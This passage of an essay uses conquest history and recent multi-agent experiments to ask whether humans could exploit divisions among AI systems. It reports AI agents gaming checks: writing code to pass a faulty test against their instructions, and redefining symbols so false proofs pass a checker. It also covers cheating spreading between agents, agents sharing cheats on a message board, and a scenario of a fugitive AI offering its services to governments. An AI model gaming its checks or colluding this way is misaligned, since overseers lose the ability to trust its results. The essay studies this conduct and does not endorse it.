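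That answer is weak, because the only evidence that the Spanish were united is that they won. Local rulers did try to exploit Spanish splits. The Aztec emperor Moctezuma, by then Cortés's prisoner, exchanged messages with the commander of the second Spanish force, but Cortés defeated that force within weeks. Manco Inca later sheltered fugitives from the losing side of the Spanish civil war, and they murdered him. These examples suggest that splits among newcomers may be too short for locals to exploit, or the refugees from them too dangerous.

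Critics of the essay argue that disease was the main reason the conquerors won. Smallpox may have killed more than half the population of the Inca empire. Critics also point out that Europeans had no such advantage in Africa and conquered most of it only in the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that the locals would have greatly outnumbered the Spanish even after losing 90 percent of their people. But a state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its strength could fall by much more than 90 percent. And Afonso captured ports, which is a smaller achievement than conquering an empire.

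All three cases are also successes. Kokotajlo expected to find a third example before he had heard of Afonso, which is some evidence for the pattern, but he was looking for another victory. Aurangzeb's defeat of the East India Company in 1690 shows that newcomers could lose when the local power held together. The cases also suggest that rival AI systems might exploit divisions among humans more easily than humans could exploit divisions among the systems. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the fugitive system Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin to use it.

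### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Recent experiments with groups of AI agents mostly show how the agents influence each other rather than how they bargain. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report on multi-agent risks distinguishes conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate. Researchers have added another problem, the spread of bad behaviour by example.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could fail honestly, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code that passed the test.

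Seven percent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent after seeing only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat still cheated.

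Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Over five rounds, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. The share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. Copies of one model can therefore act differently for a while, but in these networks the difference came from what each had seen.

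Warnings from honest agents worked fairly well against cheating. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Cheating didn't always last, either. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

Models from different developers behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A mixed group might include a useful dissenter, but people couldn't safely assume in advance which developer's model it would be.

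Vaid's agents had no rival goals, nothing to divide and no agreement to keep, so the results are weak evidence about whether competing systems would make a deal. They do show that agents can come to break the same human rule without a deal, which would make splits between them rarer.

A 2026 Google DeepMind experiment that gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove produced an actual division. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. The automatic checker accepted these false proofs, and the system stored them in a library the other agents used. The agents had genuinely solved 37 of the problems by then, and tbreak reported that they produced false proofs for the other 34 in 27 minutes.

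About 24 percent of the agents opposed the cheating. They checked the false proofs, warned others, refused to take part and sent complaints, but they had no way to stop it. But agents don't always object. In one incident, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. The paper suggests that the agents who found the board were probably those already looking for ways to cheat.

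The objectors in the DeepMind experiment openly sided with the human rules, which gave outsiders a better opportunity than most third parties in history had. But a person who wanted to help them before the last problem fell would have had less than half an hour. Kennan's staff, who were unusually quick, took two days to recognise the Yugoslav split after Moscow announced it.
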